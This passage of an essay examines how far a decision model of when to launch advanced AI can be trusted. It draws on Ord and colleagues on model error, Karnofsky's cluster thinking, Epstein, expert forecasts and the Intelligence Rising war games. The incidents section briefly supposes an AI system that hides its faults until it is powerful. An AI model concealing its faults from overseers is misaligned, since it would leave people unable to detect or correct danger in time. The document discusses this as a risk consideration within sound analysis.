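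The earlier version of the model with a careless rival illustrates how much weight the output should get. If the rival's yearly launch hazard is 0.1, launching immediately has a lead of only 4.4 points in that version, which is too small to change the planner's decision to wait. The lead reaches 20 points at a hazard of about 0.27, when the rival would launch within four years on average. A planner who gives a 40% probability to a rival with that higher hazard should be indifferent between launching now and waiting five years, which each score 60%. Waiting two years scores about 62%, better than either, although neither version of the model would recommend it on its own.

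The 0.6 is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues suggest splitting it into the chance that the background theory is adequate, the chance that the model applies the theory adequately, and the chance that the calculations are correct. For example, values of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.94 multiply to about 0.6. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so a model could be adequate for ranking strategies but not for scoring them.

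Past errors offer rough guidance on the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's 19th-century calculation that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed on theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. For calculations, audits of spreadsheets in real use have found errors in about 88% of them, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had mistakes in roughly 11% of the statistical results. Most such errors are presumably too small to change a conclusion, but outsiders found larger ones in Bostrom's table of waiting times and in Smith and Winkler's paper.

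Adding a second, independent model helps more than refining the first. Suppose the second model also gives the five-year wait a 13.4-point lead and is also sound with probability 0.6. The chance that both are wrong is then 16%, and the other evidence would have to favour an immediate launch by about 70 points in those cases to cancel the lead. If both models leave out rivals, however, they fail together. The chance that both are wrong is then 40% again, and an advantage of 20 points in those cases is enough to cancel the lead.

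A planner who uses this formula should not also widen the model's error in the weighting rule to allow for the same doubt, because that would count the doubt twice.

### One long calculation or many perspectives

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues for limiting the influence of any single model more strictly. Sequence thinking means putting a best guess for every question into one chain of reasoning and accepting the conclusion. Cluster thinking means judging a decision from several perspectives and weighting each conclusion by how likely its perspective is to hold up under further study.

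Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. In the long calculation, the analyst cuts the space charity's estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn for various doubts, leaving one part in 8,000, and the space charity still comes out ahead. The vaccine charity keeps a quarter of its estimate, so the space charity ranks higher whenever its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as large. An estimate that includes all the people who might ever live in space can easily be that large. In cluster thinking, the huge estimate is one weak reason to favour the space charity, and the vaccine charity's better track record and expert support outweigh it.

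Karnofsky's main argument is that one missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. He also thinks such mistakes usually make an unusual action look better than it is, because people tend to overlook the ways a plan can fail. Successful forecasting systems combine several models and limit the influence of any whose result is far from the others. Someone who is drunk and has a clever argument for jumping from a height should distrust the argument, however large the promised benefit. Karnofsky thinks nearly everyone considering a strange and drastic step should apply a milder version of that caution.

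The weighting rule already does part of what Karnofsky wants. Suppose the prior is that a strategy has no effect on risk, give or take a factor of 2. A claim that the strategy cuts risk 1,000-fold, give or take a factor of 1,000, raises the estimated reduction only to 1.07-fold, while a claim of a 3-fold cut, give or take a factor of 1.5, raises it to about 2.3-fold. But the rule protects the planner only if the modeller reports the 1,000-fold uncertainty, and Karnofsky's cap is meant for cases where nobody has noticed the uncertainty.

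Capping the weight of any one perspective means giving too little weight to a strange conclusion when it is right. Karnofsky's cluster thinking gives weight to conventional wisdom and to what seems normal, and both have been poor guides to the speed of AI progress. Separate perspectives can also share a source, just as estimates can. Because people rarely write down how they weigh their perspectives, outsiders can't easily check whether they share one.

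Karnofsky accepts much of that. He says the world needs more sequence thinking than it has, because explicit chains of reasoning let people find ideas that conventional wisdom would suppress, and understand a subject deeply enough to make predictions in unfamiliar conditions. He thinks GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations probably helped more by making its staff clarify and debate their opinions than by showing which charities were best. He uses explicit chains to explore a question, but considers many perspectives when making the final choice.

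*Why Model?* (Epstein 2008) gives the strongest reply to people who distrust models altogether. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running an implicit model, with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency. When people ask Epstein whether he can validate his model, he asks whether they can validate theirs. A planner who feels that five years is about the right time to wait is relying on unstated values for R, s and h. Epstein doubts that anyone could run a sensitivity analysis on a model in someone's head.

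This is a good reason to write the model down, though it doesn't make the explicit model more accurate than the intuition. Karnofsky observes that the inputs to an uncertain calculation are intuitions too, and that people may judge the value of space colonisation less accurately than the choice in front of them. A planner whose intuition disagrees with the model should therefore look for the input or equation responsible. If the planner finds that the model omits a rival, the intuition was right and the model needs changing. If the planner can't find anything, the intuition deserves less weight, though it may still deserve some.

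### Forecasts, past cases, incidents and games

The planner also needs to know how the other evidence tends to be wrong. Expert forecasts of AI have mostly been too low. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) looked back at a 2022 tournament in which experts and professional forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores and computing power. For the questions due to resolve in 2024 or 2025, every forecast was too low.

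As with METR's human timings, averaging many forecasts does not remove an error they share. The planner can correct for forecasters' past bias, but may overcorrect if they have since learned from it. For forecasts of how much a strategy would reduce the risk of catastrophe, the planner has no record from which to estimate a bias.

Past cases are real, but there are few of them, and the planner chooses which ones count as similar. Someone who compares AI with electricity will worry less than someone who compares it with nuclear weapons. The fact that no earlier technology has wiped out humanity is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to record the opposite. One argument for the safety of particle accelerators had the same flaw. It held that cosmic rays have struck the Earth with similar energies for billions of years without destroying it. As Ord and colleagues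 recount, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed in 2005 that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. They corrected the argument and still found the risk to be tiny, but by then an accelerator had been running for five years with a safety case that relied on the flawed version.

Incidents are smaller failures that happen often enough to count, so they can be used to test a model before the outcome it predicts. Ord and colleagues recommend this test for any risk estimate that also implies a rate of lesser disasters. If a simulation implies one serious accident with an AI system every ten years and three happen in a single year, either the simulation is wrong or an event with a probability of about 1 in 6,500 has occurred. Years with few reported accidents are much less informative, since companies may not report accidents and a system that hides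 its faults may cause none until it is powerful. Small accidents may also have different causes from large ones, in which case preventing the small ones would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Strategy games give evidence about how people might react to each other, whereas most simulations are built on assumptions about those reactions. In Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team decides how to spend its AI research effort and takes up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything and can be secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes with dice. Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, and then compared what they had seen.

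They report that good outcomes almost always required coordination between rivals. Pausing before AI reached general human-level ability often prevented a catastrophe, though they consider such pauses perhaps less realistic. Teams stole AI models or research secrets in every game. When one side was about to deploy a radically transformative system, the side that was behind often attacked to stop it.

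These patterns deserve less weight than frequencies from 43 independent trials. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions (including how safe an advanced AI turned out to be), compared notes throughout, and wrote the paper. If they believed that cooperation makes AI safer, cooperation would tend to succeed in their games. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. The players were mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America, many of them already interested in AI risk, so a team playing China showed what such people expect China to do. The game also gave start-ups only a minor role, although start-ups were producing many of the best systems. The facilitators acknowledge all of this in the paper.

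The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts so that players would experience rapid change, and the faster pace proved closer to what happened.

Games are most useful for finding moves that a simulation leaves out. In the delay model, nobody attacks to prevent a launch. Suppose that any launch without a treaty carries a 10% chance of an attack that ruins the outcome. Like the post-launch war in an earlier example, this risk alone leaves the order of the strategies unchanged. But if the planner could use a five-year wait to negotiate a treaty that removes the danger, waiting would score 73.4% and launching now 54%, and the lead would grow from 13 points to 19. The modeller can't learn from a game whether the chance of an attack is 10% or 1%, but does get a reason to add treaties and attacks to the equations.

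### Models as a source of concepts

Some AI safety researchers think good reasoning about the future comes mostly from finding the right concepts, and much less from calculating probabilities. Two people who argue about whether AI will have a "fast takeoff" may mean different things by the term. If they instead ask how many months will separate the automation of coding from the automation of all AI research, they may find they agree, or at least learn what they disagree about. Building a model pushes people towards this more precise kind of question, because equations need defined quantities.

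On this view, a model can be worth building even if its output deserves almost no weight. Epstein lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, among them explaining, guiding data collection, revealing trade-offs and disciplining policy debate. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes without predicting when they will happen. Simple epidemic equations are wrong in detail, but generations of students have learned from them why an epidemic dies out once enough people are immune.

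The delay model's most lasting contribution may be to show planners which risks to compare. They can weigh the risk that safety work removes against the risk that waiting adds, and look for evidence on each, without believing that R is 0.4 or that five years is the right answer. The model also shows why the current level of risk is not enough to decide whether to wait, since even a very dangerous system is a poor reason to wait if nobody is making it safer.

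Concepts can mislead as well, and changing a model's numbers does not expose a bad concept. A planner who has worked with the delay model for a month will tend to ask when to launch. If advanced AI arrives through hundreds of releases by different companies, there is no single launch to time, and it may be more useful to ask which abilities to release, to whom, and after what tests. The researchers who stress concepts also disagree about which are good. Some would drop "fast takeoff" as too vague to use. Others think the difference between sudden and gradual progress is one of the main reasons people disagree about AI risk, and that replacing it with a list of dates would hide the disagreement. Nobody has rules for choosing concepts comparable to the rules for combining probabilities, but a planner can build two models around different concepts and check whether they lead to different recommendations.
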